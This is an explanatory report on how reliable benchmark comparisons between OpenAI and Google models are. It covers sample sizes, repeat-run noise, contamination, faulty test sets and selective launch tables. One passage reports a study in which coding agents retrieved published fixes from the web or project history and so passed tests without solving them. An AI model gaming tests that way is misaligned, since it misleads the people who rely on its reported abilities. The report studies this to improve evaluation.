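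AA-Briefcase has the same structure, because the tasks within each of its four projects share files. GDPx is less clear-cut, because its makers chose its eleven fields deliberately. The margin in the table is reasonable for someone who cares about exactly those fields, but someone who wants to generalise to other kinds of expert work should treat the fields as groups. If grouping widened the separate-samples margin by more than about a third, Astra's lead over Neon would no longer exceed it, although pairing would narrow the margin.

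### How many questions are enough?

Before running a test, its designers can work out how many questions they need. They choose the gap *δ* that they want to detect, how often they will accept a false alarm (usually 5%) and how often they want to catch a real gap of that size (usually 80%, known as the test's power). For two separate samples, the number of questions per model is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)) / *δ*²

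The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the test's power. Reliably detecting a 3-point gap between models scoring around 90% takes about 1,570 questions. With 198 questions, the same test would detect a real 3-point gap only about one time in six, and it could reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more. Confirming a half-point lead like GPT-5.2's would take roughly 45,000 questions, and confirming Neon's lead over Astra on LiveBench, 87.4% to 84.9%, would take about 3,000.

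Pairing reduces the number of questions needed. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3-point gap needs about 785. In another example, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, Miller calculates that a 3-point gap needs 969 questions and recommends at least 1,000 for new tests. The example mistakenly uses a variance that matches a correlation of one third. The stated correlation of 0.5 would give about 730 questions, but the recommendation is still sensible.

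Most of the tests behind current rankings are far smaller. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 40 problems for the physics test CritPt, 66 for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 70 for Terminal-Bench-Science. These three tests make up 35% of the Intelligence Index. The firm runs each problem three or five times to compensate, but this doesn't increase the number of different problems. If every test in the index is treated as scored right or wrong, with scores near 50%, the margin of error on the gap between two models' totals is roughly three to five points. Neon's one-point lead over Carbon is well within that margin.

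### The same test run twice

A model's score also changes when a tester repeats the same test, because the software picks each token partly at random. The change can be large on a long task, since an early choice affects everything after it. In one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of work in business software, a Gemini model scored 0.10 on its first two attempts and 0.70 on its third. A Qwen model from Alibaba scored 0.80 on its first attempt and 0.10 on its third. A tester who ran the task only once could have reported either model as far better.

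Averages over many tasks are steadier than results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the open model GLM-5.1 five times on its coding benchmark, and the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 points on a 100-point scale. But of the 32 test cases, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs and failed them in others.

The largest study of this kind is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). It tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects. Each model ran with two harnesses and at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. The study ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points,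 depending on the combination. One model averaged 23.9%, but its runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, did not make the runs identical. Rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences. In one case, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens and then chose slightly different words. One run then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

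Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise because it changes the model under test. At temperature zero, a model will always get a true-or-false question right if it would otherwise get it right 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it would otherwise get it right 40% of the time. This removes the randomness within each question but increases the differences between questions. Running each question several times is the better way to reduce noise. In Miller's worked example, two runs per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

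Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, a tester needs about 9 runs per system to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point one. Those runs can show that one system does better on the 500 tasks in the test, but whether it would also do better on 500 new tasks depends on the question sampling described above. The three models in their study were also weaker than Astra or Neon, whose results may vary by a different amount between runs.

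In the same study, one model solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. The 52.9% figure matters most to a user who can check the work and rerun it, while the 15.5% figure matters most to one who can't.

### False leads among many comparisons

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single comparison. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.2 opened with ten test scores, and Google's launch table for Gemini 3 Pro covered twenty benchmarks. If two models were equally able and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one falsely significant gap would be 40% across ten tests and 64% across twenty. A simple fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With twenty tests, a gap must then reach about 3 standard errors instead of 1.96.

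By that standard, Astra's lead over Neon on GDPx, at 2.7 standard errors, is large enough for a reader who set out to compare those two models. For a reader who searched all fifteen pairings of the top six models for interesting gaps, the threshold rises to about 2.9, and the lead falls just short unless the two models' results are correlated.

Picking the winner after the fact also inflates its score. Suppose twenty models all have a true score of 90% on a 198-question test and make their mistakes independently. The best of them will score nearly 94% on average by luck, and will probably drop back on a new version of the test. Choosing the tests after the fact has a similar effect. SlashGear explains that it looked for benchmarks on which ChatGPT did better, and mentions others, such as Humanity's Last Exam, on which Gemini led. Its three examples therefore can't establish which model is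 better overall, even where the gaps are large.

### What error bars cannot repair

All these calculations account only for chance, not for errors that repeat in every run, such as those caused by faulty answer keys or by questions that the models saw in training. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%, the small open model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs in Epoch AI's tests. It often failed to give its answer in the required format, and the scoring program counted those answers as wrong. More runs would have reduced the random error in the average but not the error caused by the scoring.

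Different test settings can also produce gaps that chance does not explain. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the difference to how each side ran the test, but could not find the exact cause because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

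## Do benchmark scores measure the ability they are named after?

Yi-34B-Chat's low score on GPQA Diamond reflected its trouble with the answer format as well as its knowledge of science. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

Four faults commonly make language model tests worse measures of the abilities they are named after. The training data may contain the test's questions or answers, a problem called contamination. A developer may tune a model towards a particular test. The questions, the answer key or the grading program may contain mistakes. Even without these problems, the task may be a poor stand-in for the ability.

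### Choosing a task to stand for an ability

Nobody can measure mathematical reasoning directly, so a test-maker has to choose a task and a scoring rule to represent it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the official one.

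The choice of questions can narrow what a test measures. Some benchmarks use problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

Bean and colleagues examined how carefully test-makers handle such choices. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark, and had 29 experts answer 21 questions about each one.

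| What the benchmark's paper does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the test measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Reuses earlier benchmarks or human exams | 38.2% |
| Reports uncertainty or runs a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost every paper had at least one weakness, and nearly half of the definitions concerned abilities whose meaning researchers dispute. The percentages are approximate because when two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also stops in 2024 and leaves out tests that companies publish without a conference paper, so it describes the research field that current tests came from but does not cover newer tests such as GDPx or AA-Briefcase.

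*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after, scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other more than with scores on tests of other abilities. Epoch AI found that benchmark scores correlate strongly overall, but tests of the same ability don't correlate much more than tests of different abilities.

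Benchmarks can also cover too little of a subject. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found 21 machine learning questions in Humanity's Last Exam and 85 in MMLU-Pro, with several areas of the subject barely represented. Results on 21 questions are too narrow to support a claim about machine learning ability in general.

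### Keeping test questions out of the training data

Developers gather much of their training text from the web, where many benchmarks are published in full, often with the answers. A model that has trained on a question may answer it correctly without being able to solve a new question of the same kind. Bean and colleagues note that models are likely to train on benchmark questions even when developers act in good faith.

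Developers can use three kinds of check to remove test material from training data. The simplest splits each test question into short runs of consecutive words and discards training documents that contain the same runs. This takes little computation and catches exact copies, but it misses paraphrases and translations. The second converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and flags training text whose numbers are close to those of a test question. In the third, a language model reads the two texts and judges whether one reveals the content of the other.

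Training on paraphrased test questions can inflate a model's benchmark score. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a small Llama model, with 13 billion parameters, on reworded test questions. The model then matched GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

Test-makers can put a canary string, a unique piece of meaningless text, in their files so that developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. This works only if people who copy the questions also copy the string.

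Outsiders cannot verify whether test items were in either company's training data, because neither company publishes that data. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that model family, lists broad categories, such as public web documents, code, images, audio and video. Outsiders can only test the finished model. If it reproduces a test item, the item was in the training data, but an item it doesn't reproduce may also have been there and improved its answers.

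### Tuning towards a test

A developer can also raise a score without training on a single test question. Google is unusually open about this in its report. To improve Gemini 2.5's handling of long inputs, its researchers used "hill-climbing", which means repeatedly changing the model and keeping the changes that raise a chosen score. Their targets included three public benchmarks, LOFT, MRCR-V2 and VideoMME, and the report gives state-of-the-art results on all three. This is ordinary engineering and may well have made the model better with long documents in general. But a test that guided development is no longer an independent check on the result, and a rival tuned for other tests would look worse on these.

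Bean and colleagues describe the same effect across the whole field. When everyone tries to improve on one popular benchmark, researchers keep the methods that suit it. Liang and colleagues call it "biased overtraining" when a developer concentrates on the subjects it expects testers to examine and neglects the rest.

The same change to training data can improve a model's ability and contaminate a test. Google put more code from software repositories into Gemini 2.5's pre-training, and the model scored 67.2% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, up from 34.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Training on more code should improve a model's programming, but it also makes it more likely that the training data includes the projects that the test's tasks come from.

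### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI, the model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and must write the fix itself. Hidden tests check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, three to each task, and in August 2024 published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

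By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task's tests required a function name that the description never mentions, so a correct program that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single error in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

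These faults affect 82 tasks, or 16% of the set, whereas Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%. If nobody could fairly solve those 82 tasks, an excellent programmer with no memory of the test would score about 84%. The leading models were already close to that score, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They make up 6.2% of the test, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months. One of the 31 required a setting that its description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the setting had probably been added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, the web framework involved. Django's release notes contain this kind of information. A filter that removes copies of the test from training data would not remove them, and a developer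 who wants a model to write good Django code would want to keep them.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. Because GPT-5 had the official solutions, OpenAI had a second model check the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced material from some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 produced an official fix from a short snippet of the task description, Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's wording and fix from little more than its ID.

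On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder test from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a note from the Center for AI Safety, had also adopted the newer test because models were nearing the ceiling of the old one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version history.

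Faulty questions distort comparisons more as models improve. Islam and colleagues cite error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. A few wrong answer keys hardly matter when models score 60%, but if two models score 93% and 94% on MMLU, the difference may arise because one matched more of the wrong keys. As scores near the maximum and a benchmark becomes saturated, a growing share of the questions that models still fail are faulty.

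### Giving models questions they have not seen

Researchers can test whether a model is relying on memory by rewriting known questions and checking whether its score holds. GSM-Symbolic, from 2024, does this with templates that turn one school math problem into many by changing details such as names and numbers. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on newly written questions similar to GSM8K's, which probably means that the original questions had leaked into the training data. A lower score may not be due to memorization alone, since new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

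Islam and colleagues generated 1,854 new multiple-choice questions from five textbooks on machine learning and finance. To test for memorisation, they hid one of the wrong options and asked the model to guess its exact text. The question doesn't determine what a wrong option says, so a correct guess suggests that the model has seen the question before. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all guessed correctly far more often on three older public tests than on the new questions. Some wrong options follow a pattern that a model can work out, which may explain why some guesses were correct even on the new questions. The design also has a conflict, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them before both were tested on them.

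Liang and colleagues replace all the questions in their benchmark, ArxivRollBench, every six months. A program turns passages from recent research papers in eight fields, from physics to economics, into three kinds of question. The model must put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps with the right sentences, or choose the sentence that comes next. The researchers keep each set of questions secret until they have tested the models, then publish it and retire it.

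On the 1,121 questions in the 2026 edition, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 55.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 54.4%, each with a standard error of 1.5 points, so the result is a tie. On the gap-filling questions, both models scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Either those questions are extremely hard, or many of them have no clear right answer.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than many on the list, scored 0.0%. Random guessing would score far higher, so ignorance cannot explain the result. The model replied to every question, but the scoring rules count a reply in the wrong format as a wrong answer. The study's original set-up also cut replies off after 50 tokens, which can stop a model that reasons at length before it reaches its answer. In the 2025 edition, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 44.3%, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.2%. Using fresh questions protected the test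 against contamination, but its grading was still faulty.

Liang and colleagues also try to measure how much public tests overstate a model's ability. In the simplest case, they subtract the score on a private test from the score on a public test in the same subject and divide by the average of the two. A result of 1 means that the public score was three times the private one. Microsoft's Phi models and Alibaba's Qwen models had the largest gaps, with values above 1. Part of such a gap must come from differences between the tests, since putting sentences in order is a different task from answering exam questions. The published scores cover open models, so they don't show whether ChatGPT's models or Gemini's gain more from public tests.

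### Does the fault hit both models equally?

For a comparison, an inflated score matters less than unequal inflation. Suppose a model can solve a share *p* of a test's questions by ability and has memorised the answers to a share *c*, spread at random over the test. Its score will be:

Score = *p* + *c*(1 − *p*)

Memorised answers can make a weaker model score higher than a stronger one. In a hypothetical example, model A has a true ability of 60% and model B has 58%. If both have memorised a fifth of the answers, A scores 68.0% and B scores 66.4%, so the order is right but the gap has shrunk from 2 points to 1.6. If A has memorised 5% and B 20%, A scores 62.0% and B 66.4%, so the weaker model scores higher. Even if B had memorised only 5% and A none, A's lead would be gone.

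Measurements on real models show that benchmark scores can be inflated very unequally. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* examines what happens when a coding agent can reach the published fix while it works. The study comes from Cursor, which sells a programming tool and its own model, Composer. An auditing program reviewed 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 and classified 63% of the successes as cases where the agent had found the existing fix instead of working one out. Most of these fixes came from the public web, and some from the project's own history.

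Jain then ran the tests again after removing that history and blocking almost all internet access. These are the results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test:

| Model and effort setting | Open access | Restricted access | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
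| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5 fell from second place to last, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from last to second. GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.6 by 2.7 points with open access and trailed it by 0.9 afterwards. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, since even a 500-task test would have a margin of error of about five points. The unequal falls in score are more informative, and they also depend on the effort setting. GPT-5.5 lost 1.1 points at medium effort, 2.6 at high and 3.4 at xhigh, so scores at the settings companies prefer to advertise may be the most inflated.

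The restrictions probably also blocked some legitimate help, since programmers may look up documentation. The drops in score are therefore an upper estimate of how much copying had raised the results. Cursor has a stake in the subject because it promotes its own private test, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed the later project history from the test files.

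Jain tested no Gemini model. Contamination affects both ChatGPT and Gemini, but the evidence doesn't establish how much it favours either. OpenAI found leaked tasks in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash but published examples, not a rate for each model. The guessing test also pointed to contamination in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on older public tests. A narrow lead for either company on a public test of that age could therefore be due to a difference in exposure. The zeros on ArxivRollBench are easier to interpret, because a grading fault that gives one company's model a zero and spares the other's makes the comparison worthless, whatever the size of the gap.

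### Private, renewed and harder tests

Test-makers have responded by keeping their questions secret, replacing them regularly and making them harder. OpenAI, for instance, points to GDPval, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. New questions have become cheap to generate. Islam and colleagues spent $515 on 1,854 questions, although experts took about 24 minutes to check each one they inspected.

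Liang and colleagues object that nobody outside can repeat a private test or see how its owner ran it, and that everyone has to trust the owner not to leak questions or favour a customer. The questions are not completely secret either, because a tester has to send them to OpenAI's or Google's servers to test GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon, and then rely on the company not to train on them.

Keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder to find. OpenAI's engineers could find the function name that no description mentioned because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are public. If a secret benchmark has the same fault in a third of its tasks, only its owner can discover it, and the owner is sometimes a company with a model in the ranking. ArxivRollBench partly avoids this problem by publishing each set of questions after use, which lets outsiders examine the questions behind a surprising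 score. However, they can do so only once the ranking is out, and the next edition will use different questions.

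## What do the companies' own comparisons leave out?

When OpenAI or Google releases a model, it usually publishes a table or set of charts the same day comparing the model's scores with those of its rivals. The company picks the tests, rivals and settings, and writes the footnotes. The comparison can therefore be misleading even if every number in it is correct. Google's first launch of Gemini is the best-known example.

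### The launch of December 2023

On 6 December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, an exam of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.0 gives the results for two ways of running the exam:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples before each question | 83.7% | 86.4% |
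| 32 sampled chains of reasoning | 90.04% | 87.29% |

The first row shows the usual method, in which the model reads five solved questions and then answers a new one. With 32 chains, the model writes out its reasoning 32 times for each question. If enough chains reach the same answer, that answer counts. Otherwise the tester uses the answer from a run that always takes the most probable token. This method added 6.3 points to Gemini Ultra's score and 0.9 to GPT-4's, which reversed their order. On a test this long, the margin of error on the gap is under one point, so chance doesn't explain either model's lead.

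Google's report printed both rows, but the table in its launch announcement compared Ultra's 90.0% with 32 chains to GPT-4's 86.4% with five examples, and put GPT-4's 87.29% in a footnote. The public could not try Ultra until two months after the announcement. Bard, Google's assistant at the time, ran the smaller Gemini Pro.

Google also released a six-minute video in which Gemini seemed to talk with a person in real time about drawings and objects on a table. Google disclosed in the video's description that it had cut the delays and shortened the replies. It later confirmed to Bloomberg that it had given the model still images and written prompts, not live video and speech. In one scene, Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors from a person's silent hand gestures, but the prompt Google published on its developer blog included a hint that the gestures were a game.

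Outsiders could test Gemini Pro, and a group led from Carnegie Mellon University did so within two weeks of its release. In *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a similar OpenAI model. Google had reported Pro ahead of GPT-3.5 on six of eight benchmarks, but the group found it close behind on every task they tried. Pro made errors in arithmetic with many digits, its multiple-choice answers depended on the order of the options, and its content filter blocked some questions. It did comparatively well at writing in languages other than English and at long chains of reasoning. The group did not test Ultra, so their results neither support nor undermine the claim about it.

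### Forty rows for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the launch post for that model, calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and backs this with 40 rows of scores. The other columns hold GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 13 rows only OpenAI's models have a score. The Gemini column has a number in eight:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
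|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 61.2 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% | 19.1% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 64.9% | 56.3% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 53.5% | 43.6% |
| Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 61.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 93.7% | 95.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | 60.9% | 52.1% |

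Astra leads Gemini in all eight rows, but its 0.7-point lead on GPQA Diamond amounts to between one and two questions, and its 0.3-point lead on DeepSWE, a programming test, means as little. The comparison is also uneven. OpenAI used Google's newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, released only the day before, but Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, and Astra was OpenAI's most expensive model.

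OpenAI did print results that went against it. A Claude model beats Astra in four of these eight rows and in a fifth row elsewhere in the table, Humanity's Last Exam with tools. In the text around the table, OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, even though Claude models lead in three of the table's six coding rows. The table omits Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, although that model came out on the same day as Gemini 3.8 Flash and scored higher than Astra on the Intelligence Index, which is in the table.

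Each company chooses tests that match what its models do. The 40 rows in OpenAI's table include no test of understanding video or speech, which Gemini models accept as input. Google's notes on Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini for very hard problems, cover the image test MMMU-Pro, the mathematics and physics olympiads and Codeforces programming contests, none of which are in OpenAI's table.

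In October, EconoTimes pointed out that OpenAI had also given no result for Astra on one of its own tests, GDPval, which measures professional work in 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of the test, found that Astra scored about 80 Elo points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. At that gap, graders would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 39% of the time. OpenAI did not explain the omission in its announcement, and Astra beat Sol by about as much on AA-Briefcase, another test of office work. In November, OpenAI included a second version of GDPval in its charts for GPT-6.2.

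Google made a similar choice when it launched Gemini 4 Neon, comparing it with GPT-6.2 Sol instead of GPT-6.2 Astra because Neon's price is much nearer to Sol's. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 a day earlier with little comparison to Google's models. The only rival named in Newsroom America's summary of the main claims, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Google's strongest model had by then been out for three weeks, at first for selected users, and Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, had credited it with state-of-the-art results in cybersecurity and on long tasks.

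### Attempts, effort and harness

A company can raise a score by letting the model try several times and submitting the best or most common answer. In its Gemini 2.5 report, Google lists a score of 67.2% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified with several attempts and 59.6% with one. In its notes on a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google explains that xAI's higher figures for its Grok models came from a majority vote over 64 answers, and that Anthropic's came from running several attempts in parallel and scoring them internally. Mixing the two kinds of figure in one table can by itself create a gap of seven or eight points.

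Effort settings matter as much. OpenAI's table reports each model's best score at any effort level. On Artificial Analysis's current Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra scores 57 at its maximum setting, 52 at medium and 43 at low, so a rival's table that used the medium setting would show it five points lower. Independent testers also struggle to match settings, because the companies' effort scales have no common unit. On Chartography, a test of reading professional charts, Surge AI lists Gemini 4 Argon at "High" with 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra at "Max" with 71%.

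The harness made the largest difference. OpenAI's table gives Astra 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, against 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra reached that score with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. At low effort, Astra scored 98.0% with the first harness and 17.5% with the standard one.

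OpenAI discloses in a footnote that it used its own harness for Astra and changed two settings, and it mentions no such change for the other models. If Opus 5's score came from the standard harness, Astra's like-for-like lead would be 32.5 points instead of 69.7, which is still large. Both set-ups are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes and labels both results.

Smaller adjustments appear in the same footnotes. On FrontierCode, where graders judge whether a project's maintainers would accept a change, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid needless files, follow the project's conventions and produce "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI adapted the instruction from one for Codex and did not tune it for the test, but it describes habits that raise scores on the test, and the footnote mentions it only for Astra. The instruction may account for some of Astra's 5.8-point lead over GPT-5.6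 Sol on the main set.

On a new test of exploiting recent flaws in the Chrome browser, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, a sevenfold difference. OpenAI says in a footnote that Sol's figure is an artefact of a 300-turn limit. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%, which reduces the difference to about 3.4 times, but the table still shows 5.5%.

### Borrowed scores and refused tasks

Running a rival's model is expensive, so companies often copy the rival's published score. According to its notes on the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview, Google took scores from the providers and, where those were missing, from public leaderboards. Copying avoids the suspicion that a company ran its rival's model badly, but the copied score depends on the rival's prompts, tools and number of attempts. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, the Claude scores in OpenAI's table reflect three changes that Anthropic made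 to the test.

A model's reported score can also change from one announcement to the next. In September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. In November it said that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. A Chinese technology blogger, 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), in *深度实测GPT-6.2 Astra，OpenAI在偏科的道路上越走越远了*, read the new model's score on OpenAI's chart as about 78%, which implies about 73% for the old one. The tasks, the scoring or the set-up had probably changed. Someone who compared the new figure with September's would see a gain of almost 19 points, while OpenAI claims about five.

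Refusals are harder to handle fairly. Anthropic's Fable models decline many requests in biology and cybersecurity, and the Fable scores in OpenAI's comparisons rest on four different treatments of the problem:

- On HealthBench Professional, when Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI let Claude Opus 5 answer it.
- On three life-science tests, OpenAI gave the Fable models no score because they refused most of the questions.
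- On ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into attacks, it used the score of Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards.
- On Agents' Last Exam in November, it used leaderboard results that exclude nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in.

OpenAI disclosed all four, and each is defensible. But the Fable column includes results from more than one model. The nine excluded tasks could also matter. On a 150-task test, for instance, they would be 6% of the tasks, about the size of the 5.5-point lead OpenAI claimed over Fable 5.2.

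### Putting cost on the axis

OpenAI changed the form of its comparison for GPT-6.2. According to 数字生命卡兹克, every chart in the announcement plots cost per task on the horizontal axis. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 78% at roughly $3 a task, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores about 73% at roughly $60. The two models have the same list prices for input and output, but Fable uses far more tokens, sometimes seven times as many for output.

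Cost per task is useful to a business that pays by the token. It matters less to a subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee, or to someone who needs the best possible answer and will pay for it. Including it also favors OpenAI in its own charts, because its models do well on cost. Artificial Analysis' independent comparison, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), found that OpenAI's models made up most of the cost frontier, the group of models that no other model beats on both score and cost. The only other companies with models on it were Anthropic and Meta, though Google released the cheaper Neon the next day.

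OpenAI also reports some leads in points and others as ratios. It gave Astra's lead on Agents' Last Exam in points, but on a benchmark of legal assignments it said Astra had more than doubled Fable 5.2's pass rate. That would be true if the pass rates were 9% and 4%, or if they were 90% and 40%.

A chart can exaggerate a gap without any change to the numbers. If a bar chart's axis starts at zero, a bar for 78% is 7% taller than one for 73%. If the axis starts at 70%, the first bar is 2.7 times as tall as the second. Charts can also be drawn incorrectly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, one of its charts had a taller bar for 52.8% than for 69.1%. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it a "mega chart screwup".

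### Why the safety tables do not line up

Both companies publish safety results with their models, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the results of its five automated tests only as changes, in percentage points, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the starting levels. Text safety changed by −10.4, an improvement, and safety with images by +3.1, which Google describes as "non-egregious" after checking the flagged answers by hand. If the text figure measures the share of replies that break Google's rules, a fall of 10.4 points could mean a drop from 12% to 1.6% or from 40% to 29.6%. Readers cannot find the level by adding up changes from earlier cards, because Google revised its tests and warns that the results are not directly comparable with those cards.

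OpenAI gives absolute rates, but on its own tests. On its computer-use safety benchmark, it reports rates of bad outcomes of 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. These rates don't describe everyday use, because OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke misbehaviour and ran the models without some of the protections its products normally add. None of the six rows in its alignment table has a score for a Gemini model. OpenAI's 2.4% can't be compared with Google's +3.1, which is a change in how a model handles images.

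The reports on the newest models divide up the risks differently. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks three categories, none of them manipulation: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google discusses automated AI research under loss of control, and concludes that some parts of the work are becoming automated but without significant end-to-end acceleration. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for self-improvement. These two statements can't establish whether the models differ in this ability or the companies set their thresholds in different places.

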